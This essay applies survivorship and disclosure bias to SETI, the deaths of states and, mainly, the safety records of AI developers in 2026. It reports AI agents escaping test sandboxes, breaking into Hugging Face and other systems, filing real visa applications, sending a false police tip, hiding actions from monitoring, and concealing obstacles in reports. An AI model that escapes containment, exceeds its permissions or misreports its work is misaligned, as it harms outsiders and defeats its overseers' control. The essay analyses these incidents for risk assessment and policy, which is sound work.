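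Kipping and colleagues assume that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which a constant hazard produces, and that the chance of detecting a civilization is proportional to its lifetime. Under these assumptions, detected civilizations last twice as long on average as civilizations in general. The result would reverse if civilizations became so quiet with age that a longer life lowered the total chance of detection. They doubt that this happens, because although the Earth leaks less radio into space than it did, pollution, satellites and growing energy use could still make humanity detectable.

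A civilization's traces, which astronomers call technosignatures, can also last much longer than the civilization. Light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, so a signal that stopped longer ago than that has already passed the Earth. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years, with durations up to a billion years. Nearly all the detectable ones had lasted a million years or more.

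Assuming a steady rate, about 10 million signatures lasting 1,000 years each must have appeared in that region over the Galaxy's history for astronomers to expect one detectable signature there now. That is roughly one for every star system in the region. Ten would be enough if each lasted a billion years, but such signatures could long outlast their makers. The Voyager probes may well outlast humanity, and some short-lived cultures on Earth left very durable walls. A billion-year-old beacon would therefore be poor evidence that its builders had survived for long.

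Detection also favours the brightest objects. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, argues that astronomers' first finds are often unusual. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbited a pulsar, the remnant of a dead star, but only eight of the 6,052 known by December 2025 do so. Seven of the 22 planets confirmed before 2000 were giants very close to their stars, though fewer than 1% of Sun-like stars have such a planet. The first civilization anyone detects may be just as unusual, and perhaps destroying itself. Kipping suggests that the brightest signal humanity could produce would come from a global nuclear war.

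The two filters favor different kinds of civilization because a long life gives others more time to notice a civilization, while brightness makes it visible from farther away. A source 100 times as bright is visible 10 times as far away, and so across 1,000 times as much space. If it lasts only a hundredth as long, it is still 10 times as likely to be detected. The two sources use the same total energy, so for a fixed amount of energy, a short-lived, bright source is easier to find than a long-lived, dim one. If brightness is fixed instead, the longer-lived source is easier to find. Balbi and Ćirković's simulations rely on lifetime and leave out signal strength, while Kipping's calculation relies on signal strength and gives every civilization the same average lifetime.

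In Kipping's model, if civilizations are loud for a millionth of the time, they must be more than 10,000 times brighter during that phase for loud ones to make up most detections. If every civilization lasts 10,000 years and has one loud phase of about four days, it must release 1% of its lifetime energy in those days, as much as it would normally release in a century. That seems a lot even for a catastrophe. Kipping says the hypothesis remains unproven.

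The first civilization astronomers detect would make survival look easier than it is if their searches mostly find old civilizations, and harder if they mostly find loud, dying ones. Astronomers have not yet detected any, so they have no data to test either idea, and a single detection would not reveal how many quiet or short-lived civilizations the search had missed.

### The deaths of states

Human history contains failures that people can count, but the best-known histories are of powers that lasted. Britain, Russia and the United States all expanded by force and still exist, so a reader might conclude that aggression is a sound policy.

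*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) studies the states that disappeared. According to anonymous student notes on the article from Knowt, 50 of the 202 states that had existed since 1816 died, 35 of them violently. A state dies in this sense when it loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so some deaths were peaceful unions that few people would call ruin.

Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival. Violent state death almost ceased after 1945. Princeton University Press' *State Death*, the publisher's account of Fazal's later book, attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld. A small country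 that has neglected its army since 1945 and stayed independent has therefore survived in unusually safe conditions. Its record is weak evidence of how it would do if the norm collapsed.

These findings weaken the idea that today's states survived because they were strong. They also suggest that states often die because of another state's aggression. A power can conquer a buffer state and survive, so that only the buffer state is counted as dead. The findings do not show whether aggressive states died more or less often than peaceful ones, because Fazal compared states by position, power, alliances and period. Testing whether aggression endangers the aggressor would require listing all the states that existed at some early date, judging how each had behaved up to then, and recording which ones later died.

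Researchers are still revising the list of past states. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, describes searching British and French archives for treaties that proved the existence of states missing from the standard register. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* adds 100 states, for a total of 363, and finds a steep fall in the number of states in the mid-nineteenth century. Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025) reports that existing registers favour Europe and the Americas and omit much of Africa and Asia. After correcting for this, it counts more states in 1825 than there are today. Many of those earlier states disappeared when European colonisers arrived.

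The omissions could substantially change the share of states that died. If the student notes are right, about 25% of the states on Fazal's list died. If a list of that size had left out 100 states, 80 of which had died, the true share would be 43%. But adding the missing states would not necessarily make aggression look worse. Many of them were victims of conquest, so including them could make the conquerors' survival look more impressive, although some of the victims had probably been conquerors in their own regions.

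## The safety records of AI developers

The leading AI developers are easy to list because none of them seems to have collapsed after a disaster it caused, whereas historians have to search archives for states that disappeared. People already use these developers' records, and the records of older technologies, to argue about how fast anyone should build AI. Survivorship bias in the strict sense explains only some of the errors in these arguments.

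### Warnings that proved wrong

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen traces the fear of AI back to the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. He argues that fire can burn down a city but also kept people warm and safe, and that most new technologies, perhaps all, have done far more good than harm. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind modern AI, made a similar case in a public debate that year. He said that the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio said AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

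The argument that people are probably overestimating the danger of AI, because they usually overestimate the danger of new technologies, relies on examples that all turned out to be safe enough to keep. Such lists leave out hydrogen airships. They also leave out leaded petrol, which public-health scientists warned against in the 1920s and which went on poisoning people for decades. A list of failed warnings looks the same whether 99% of all warnings failed or only half of them did.

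That objection does not show that the warnings about AI are right. Someone could just as easily list airships, asbestos and leaded petrol and conclude that AI will be a disaster.

A fair list would include warnings regardless of how they turned out. Suppose a historian records every warning in the past century's scientific journals that a new technology could kill very large numbers of people, and finds that 80 out of 100 were wrong. That would be evidence about AI, and a reasonable person might start from a probability of about 20% that a similar warning about AI is right, which would still justify a great deal of caution.

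The historian would have trouble scoring some of the warnings. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments restricted the gases and the worst never happened, so a careless historian might record the warning as a false alarm. Warnings of human extinction are also hard to score, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. On Thomas's view of the anthropic shadow, our survival still counts as ordinary evidence, but there have not been many such warnings. If ten independent warnings had all been wrong, the chance that the next is right could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

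The argument is stronger when it includes the reason so many warnings failed. Early boilers exploded and early engines caught fire, and engineers learned from these accidents until they became rare. AI developers may be able to do the same if early accidents are small enough to recover from and somebody notices them. AI's own accidents are better evidence of whether these conditions hold than the history of trains.

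*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that scepticism about AI risk gets plenty of media coverage but little rigorous study. It analyses three sceptical arguments other than those discussed here.

The list of alarms about AI keeps growing. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and America's aviation regulator. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US Homeland Security Secretary said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, although the secretary was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to causes such as a router installation and a software bug. A complete list would include this false alarm as well as OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the company has made for nearly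 a decade and which came true in 2026 through its own models.

### Fast releases and commercial success

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue for releasing AI widely. They believe the future will be safer if power is spread widely, because more people can then help society withstand and recover from the disruptions AI causes. They compare this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving.

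That is mainly an argument about how society learns. A defender of fast releases can also point to the record, because developers have released increasingly powerful models since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and no catastrophe has followed.

The safety record of released models, however, leaves out much of the risk that developers create, because unreleased models can also endanger people outside the company. The most serious incident so far happened during a test inside OpenAI, and its main cause was a research model that the public never had access to.

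Commercial success can also make speed look wise. In November 2026, four months after that incident, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra passed more than twice as many legal tasks as an Anthropic model at about a sixth of the cost, but notes that OpenAI chose all the tests and published no independent measurements. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it in deals linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

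A rival could reasonably conclude that speed brings in money. But sales measure how useful a product is, and a tail risk does not reduce them until the loss occurs, as with Lo's imaginary hedge fund.

### A population that catastrophe has not filtered

Surviving mutual funds look better as a group because the funds that failed are missing from the record. The same bias could make today's AI developers look safer only if some developers had failed because of the risks they took.

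No leading AI developer appears to have gone out of business because of a safety failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into real computer systems, and all three are still operating. Other developers have fallen behind or dropped out for commercial reasons, as Inflection largely did in 2024 when Microsoft hired most of its staff. A study of today's leading developers therefore includes nearly every company that has run the relevant risks.

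Companies have begun to drop out of a neighbouring industry, driverless taxis. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in December 2024. A survey of the driverless taxis now on the road would therefore leave out Cruise's record.

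For developers of the most capable models, short exposure is a much bigger problem than missing failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI now puts both GPT-6.2 models at that level. Even three months without a catastrophe would rule out only a monthly risk of one above 63%. The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release add little reassurance, because for most of that time the models were too weak to do comparable damage.

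Counting test runs, as a developer might propose, still leaves a large possible risk for future runs, even though the large companies have carried out hundreds of thousands. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a catastrophe exclude, at 95% confidence, a hazard above 1 in 100,000 per run. At that rate, another 300,000 runs would cause three catastrophes on average. This upper bound of three is the same for any number of past runs, as long as the next batch is equally large. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which may not hold when agents work together, as hundreds did in 2026.

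### When one disaster would strike everyone

Elimination cannot separate careful developers from reckless ones if a single catastrophe would remove them all. If one developer runs a 10% risk each year of causing such a catastrophe and another runs a 1% risk, both survive until either one causes it.

| After five years, out of 1,000 worlds | A catastrophe ruins only the developer that caused it | Any catastrophe ruins both |
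|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 562 | 562 |
| Only the careful one survives | 389 | 0 |
| Only the reckless one survives | 29 | 0 |
| Neither survives | 20 | 438 |

In the middle column, if one developer is still in business and the other is gone, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the survivor is the careful one. In the last column, the two always have the same record, so it can't be used to tell which one is reckless. Five clean years are still some evidence that both are careful, since the chance of such a run is 90% if both are careful and 56% if one is reckless.

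The careful developer also gains little from its care. In the last column, it has a 44% chance of ruin over the five years, nearly all of it because of its rival. The rival keeps the profits it makes by going faster but bears only part of the loss.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People would survive such a shared catastrophe and could try to trace it to a developer. The difference between careful and reckless developers would then stay hidden only until the catastrophe.

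Smaller disasters may not hurt the developer that caused them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A developer can survive such experiments because the damage falls on others, just as a conquering state outlives its neighbour.

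### The incidents of 2026

Survival is weak evidence about the hazard, so the best evidence comes from past incidents. Most known incidents involve *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. Developers test riskier agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July and think the agents were looking for material to help them pass the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's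 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found that they opened only five customer datasets.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and then linked it to the break-in.

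In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists what the company had still not disclosed. According to California's complaint, hundreds of agents acted together in the attack.

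Other cases soon followed. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure, and *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) covers a disclosure from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models. Mills (2026) reports the September incidents in *Scoop*, an article for Axios. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions the October case, which is based on a competitor's claim.

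| Made public | Developer | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test | Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker |
| July | Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during cyber tests | Anthropic disclosed it |
| July or August | Meta | A model hacked real systems during testing before release | Meta disclosed it |
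| August | Anthropic and OpenAI | Agents took unauthorised actions during security tests | The AI Security Institute disclosed it |
| September | OpenAI | Agents breached an Australian government website and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users | OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed a series of incidents |
| October | Alibaba | A model tried to send a file from a sandbox to a server in Beijing | Cohere, another AI developer, reported it |

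These cases show that sandboxes at several companies were unreliable, but they are weaker evidence of how likely an escape is to become a catastrophe. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, most of which are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Many of the attempts failed, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs when it could not complete the experiment's task any other way.

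The limited damage from the July attack seems partly due to luck. The agents had full control of a server and working credentials, and they may have done little harm mainly because they were only looking for test material. However, Hugging Face also detected and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible.

Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off, since it involved an unreleased model and unusual test conditions. But OpenAI's own investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, which could encourage the same behaviour in other tests. And on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent left its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours.

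Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down, yet Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. Perhaps Anthropic's kind of caution does little to prevent escapes, or perhaps the company looked harder for them, and the list of incidents is consistent with either explanation.

### Getting used to escapes

Some writers had expected trouble of this kind. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, December 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI companies. Both writers were concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused serious economic harm.

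The weeks before the July attack fit the pattern quite well, although the weakness was different. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

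Outcome bias may make that decision look worse than it was. If staff receive hundreds of similar alerts and nearly all are harmless, letting a test run on could be a sensible habit that failed once. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many such alerts OpenAI had dismissed and what came of them, just as the Rogers Commission needed data on the flights without seal damage. But the sandbox had already failed to keep agents off the internet in late May, and a month without harm did not fix that flaw.

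### The developer that reports looks worse

The public learns of an incident only if someone notices it and discloses it. Suppose a careful developer has 20 incidents in a year, notices 18 and publishes all 18. A careless one has 100, notices 30 and publishes 10. The careless developer had five times as many incidents, but its public record shows little more than half as many.

This disclosure bias distorts the record even though no developer has disappeared. A company that never publishes incidents will have an empty record whether its agents have escaped a hundred times or not at all, so that record is no evidence of safety. An empty record would be good evidence if the company searched thoroughly for incidents and published every one it found.

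AI developers can know of many more incidents than they publish. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but admitted to the state that there had been more than 80. If so, the company had published at most about a third. IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the figure also exceeds the number of incidents outside researchers have found.

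Counts of incidents also grow with the amount of testing. If agents try to escape in 1.5% of runs, a developer that does 200,000 runs will record 3,000 attempts, and one that does 2,000 will record 30. Rates are easier to compare, and Anthropic publishes some in its *system cards*, which report on the testing of each model. A developer can still lower its rate by choosing easier tests.

Disclosing a model's faults can also make the model look worse than its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls blocker deception. Infobae reports that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had stopped them from doing their work. A developer that never ran those tests would have no such results to disclose.

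Publicity has brought OpenAI legal trouble. Thirteen days after the company named itself, 15 states demanded answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's lawsuit in November relied partly on the company's own disclosures. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. That reply and California's claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate may both be true.

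In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a manager at a security company sees a benefit in early disclosure because organisations can fix weaknesses before criminals learn to exploit them. However, this largely benefits other organisations, while the developer faces subpoenas.

OpenAI does not deserve full credit for openness. It disclosed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and California accuses it of withholding details of other incidents. Incidents that harm outsiders are harder to hide than internal ones, so they are a somewhat fairer basis for comparing developers. But Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it, and a less capable victim might never have noticed the attack.

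### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has slowed down several times since July. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). After the escape on 20 September, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). In late September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). By November it had also agreed to give four outside research groups limited access to its internal systems, according to Inc. Russia.

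The cost of a delay is easy to see, because customers wait and rivals catch up, but nobody sees the disaster it may have prevented. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $300 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, the delay prevents $3 billion of damage. If 100 developers in the same position all delayed, about one would avoid an accident, without knowing it, and all 100 delays would look like a waste of money to shareholders. Since most of the damage would fall on outsiders, a developer that cared only about its own finances might be right not to wait.

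Some of the benefit of a pause becomes visible if the developer uses the time to look for faults. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the faults before it resumed training on 1 October. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

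Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says that internal tests had found problems with safety and with the way the model handled tasks without authorisation. Because OpenAI did not release the model, there is no way to know whether it would have caused serious harm or none at all. Anyone who judges OpenAI by its releases will see GPT-6 Astra followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the model it held back.

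## How to discount a competitor's success

A developer that watches a bolder rival release one model after another without disaster is in much the same position as the cautious shipowner. The rival's success may be a good reason to change course. To find out how good, the developer can take the evidence in this order:

1. List the actors that took the risk, and note how this one came to attention. If nobody would have looked at it after a failure, treat it as a selected survivor.
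2. Count only exposure at the present level of danger. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company put a model at its Critical level for cyber capability for the first time, so its record with that danger starts there.
3. Work out how far the remaining clean record should move the estimate of the hazard.
4. Add the near misses, and state how often such events are assumed to become catastrophes.
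5. Look for a tail risk that the record is too short to show, and find out who would bear the loss.
6. Look for evidence that would be the same whether or not a disaster had happened, such as an inspection of the safeguards.

### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, a developer has made twelve releases without a catastrophe. Before seeing that record, an observer thinks the chance of a catastrophe per release is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, each equally likely, which gives a mean of 3.7%.

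If the observer chose this developer before its first release, the chance of twelve clean releases is 98.8% at the lowest hazard, 88.6% at the middle one and 28.2% at the highest. The three hazards started out equally likely, so their new probabilities are proportional to those chances, and the mean hazard falls to about 1.8%. The answer is different if the observer found the developer in another way, or if most of the releases were of weaker models.

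| What the observer knows | 0.1% hazard | 1% hazard | 10% hazard | Mean hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance, twelve clean releases | 46% | 41% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Chosen in advance, but only three releases were as dangerous as the next one | 37% | 36% | 27% | 3.1% |
| At least one of five similar developers survived twelve releases | 36% | 36% | 29% | 3.3% |
| Picked only because it survived, among very many | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.7% |

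Even in the first row, the record is evidence mainly against the 10% hazard. It barely distinguishes a 1% hazard from a 0.1% hazard, a large difference for anyone planning hundreds of releases.

Now suppose that near misses are five times as common as catastrophes, and that two of the twelve releases were near misses. If *h* is the hazard, each release has a probability *h* of catastrophe, 5*h* of a near miss and 1−6*h* of neither. The probability of the record is then proportional to

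(5*h*)² × (1−6*h*)¹⁰

If the hazard were 10%, half of all releases would be near misses, so ten quiet releases out of twelve would be very unlikely. If it were 0.1%, one release in 200 would be a near miss, so two in twelve would also be unlikely. The probability that the hazard is 1% therefore rises to about 96%, and the probabilities of the other two hypotheses fall to about 2% each.

The near misses lower the mean hazard from 1.8% to 1.2% because they nearly eliminate the worst hypothesis. But they also make it much less likely that the developer is very safe, since the chance that the hazard is at least 1% rises from 54% to 98%.

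All of this depends on the ratio of five, which was an assumption.

| Near misses per catastrophe | 0.1% hazard | 1% hazard | 10% hazard | Mean hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 7% | 93% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 52% | 47% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 2% | 96% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.2% |

The same twelve releases can therefore support a mean hazard of 9.4% or 0.2%. An observer should report the range unless they can justify one ratio by examining which barriers held in each near miss.

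Near misses are useful evidence even when the observer picked the developer from a very large group only because it survived. With a ratio of five, the probability of the 1% hypothesis still rises to 93%, because survivors of a 10% hazard would usually have had more near misses. This inference works only if the developer has not hidden any near misses.

The fifth step can matter more than the others. Suppose an ordinary catastrophe costs $50 billion and has a 1% chance per release, for an average loss of $500 million. If each release also carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the average loss rises by $1 billion, although the disaster would probably not happen in twelve releases. A developer worth $20 billion could lose at most 2% of that trillion, so its willingness to keep releasing models is poor evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

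### How much confidence a safety case deserves

An outside reviewer can sometimes learn more in a few months than we could from a long run of clean releases. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of models with a hazard of 1% and 30% of models with a hazard of 10%. Approval then favours the lower hazard by three to one, about as much as eleven or twelve clean releases would. Approval from a reviewer who approves everything is no evidence of a lower hazard.

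Such a reviewer might examine a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

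*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues, examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. According to that part, a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring had to spot the attack within a day, staff had to update the safety case within five more, and the shutdown had to follow within one day after that. The argument had seven parts, including the reasoning that connects these claims to the evidence, and all seven had to hold.

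If the seven parts are independent and each has probability *p* of being right, the whole argument has probability *p*⁷ of being right. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion is only 48%. This argument was a fragment, so a full safety case would need even higher confidence in each part.

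The calculation may be too pessimistic. The parts share staff and budgets, so they are not fully independent, and two different arguments for the same claim could support each other. The method also penalises thoroughness, because splitting one vague claim into five precise ones usually lowers the total. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend the method mainly because it makes developers look for weak points. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on recording doubts about safety cases, warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look more rigorous than it is.

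In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe spending about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked these abilities.

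The reviewers doubted the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither disaster involved stealth. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the losses from the CrowdStrike update were well above it. The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. Too many doubts remained for them to say how much confidence the case deserved.

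The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had evidence it did not publish. They praised the company for publishing the argument at all and thought the gaps were typical of the field. A rival that has published nothing may have a much weaker argument.

Testing also covers only the failures somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests.

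Forecasts can help show how well a developer understands its own systems. Before each release, the developer and some outside forecasters could register the probability of specified failures within 90 days, including a catch-all such as "any incident that makes the company suspend access". Suppose a developer gives a 1% chance of such an incident each time, and four of its next ten releases have one. If its forecasts were right, the chance of four or more would be about two in a million. Smaller failures happen often enough to check a forecaster within a year or two, though someone who predicts them well may still misjudge a catastrophe. Registering forecasts in advance also stops anyone from choosing afterwards which releases to count.

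### Reporting rules and audits

Outsiders can do little of this if developers choose which incidents to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI began regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the first six reports were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

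Three American states have passed laws that go further. California's SB 53 is already in force, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises its duties. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, and National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the Illinois law. Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices, which Joseph Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

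| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it would reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Incidents below the threshold |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | The reports themselves, which are exempt from the state's public records law |
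| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours, and yearly findings by independent auditors | Whatever the published audit reports redact |
| Federal practices | Voluntary, published in October 2026 | Loss-of-control incidents and near misses, to three agencies | Anything a developer chooses not to share |

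Reporting thresholds matter more than deadlines. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that California officials said the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold. A law that doesn't cover the year's best-known incident will not cover most near misses either. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other.

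The federal definition is better suited to finding missing failures. It covers any significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Regulators would never record such a case under a rule that covers only injuries, but they need to count it to know how often agents leave their test environments.

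Reporting rules do not reveal incidents the developer has not noticed. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not detect it until late September. A strict law could make the careless developer in the earlier example publish all 30 incidents it noticed, but the other 70 would remain unknown. Finding those requires auditors who can search the agents' logs for themselves. The auditors would also need the number of runs to turn the counts into rates.

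GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, supports California's approach of letting companies design their own precautions while officials check their claims. It adds that the state still needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. The Illinois audits come closest to an outside check, but they mainly test whether a company has complied with the law, and a company that complies fully can still run a large tail risk.

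### Making the developer pay for tail risk

Liability and insurance can make a developer pay for a tail risk before the loss occurs. Suppose an insurer covers the $50 billion catastrophe from the illustrative example. With a mean hazard of 1.8%, the fair premium is about $880 million per release. If the insurer realises that it picked the developer from a list of survivors, the mean hazard rises to 3.7% and the premium to $1.85 billion. An insurer therefore has a strong financial reason to ask about the developers that failed. It could also charge less for safeguards that its own inspectors have tested, which would give rivals public evidence of which precautions work.

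Fines do not have this effect. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations, but these fines are for broken duties and do not increase with the danger. California's act also does not let private individuals sue over noncompliance. In November 2026, Amodei of Anthropic proposed federal rules under which companies would remain liable for harm even if they had met every safety requirement, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

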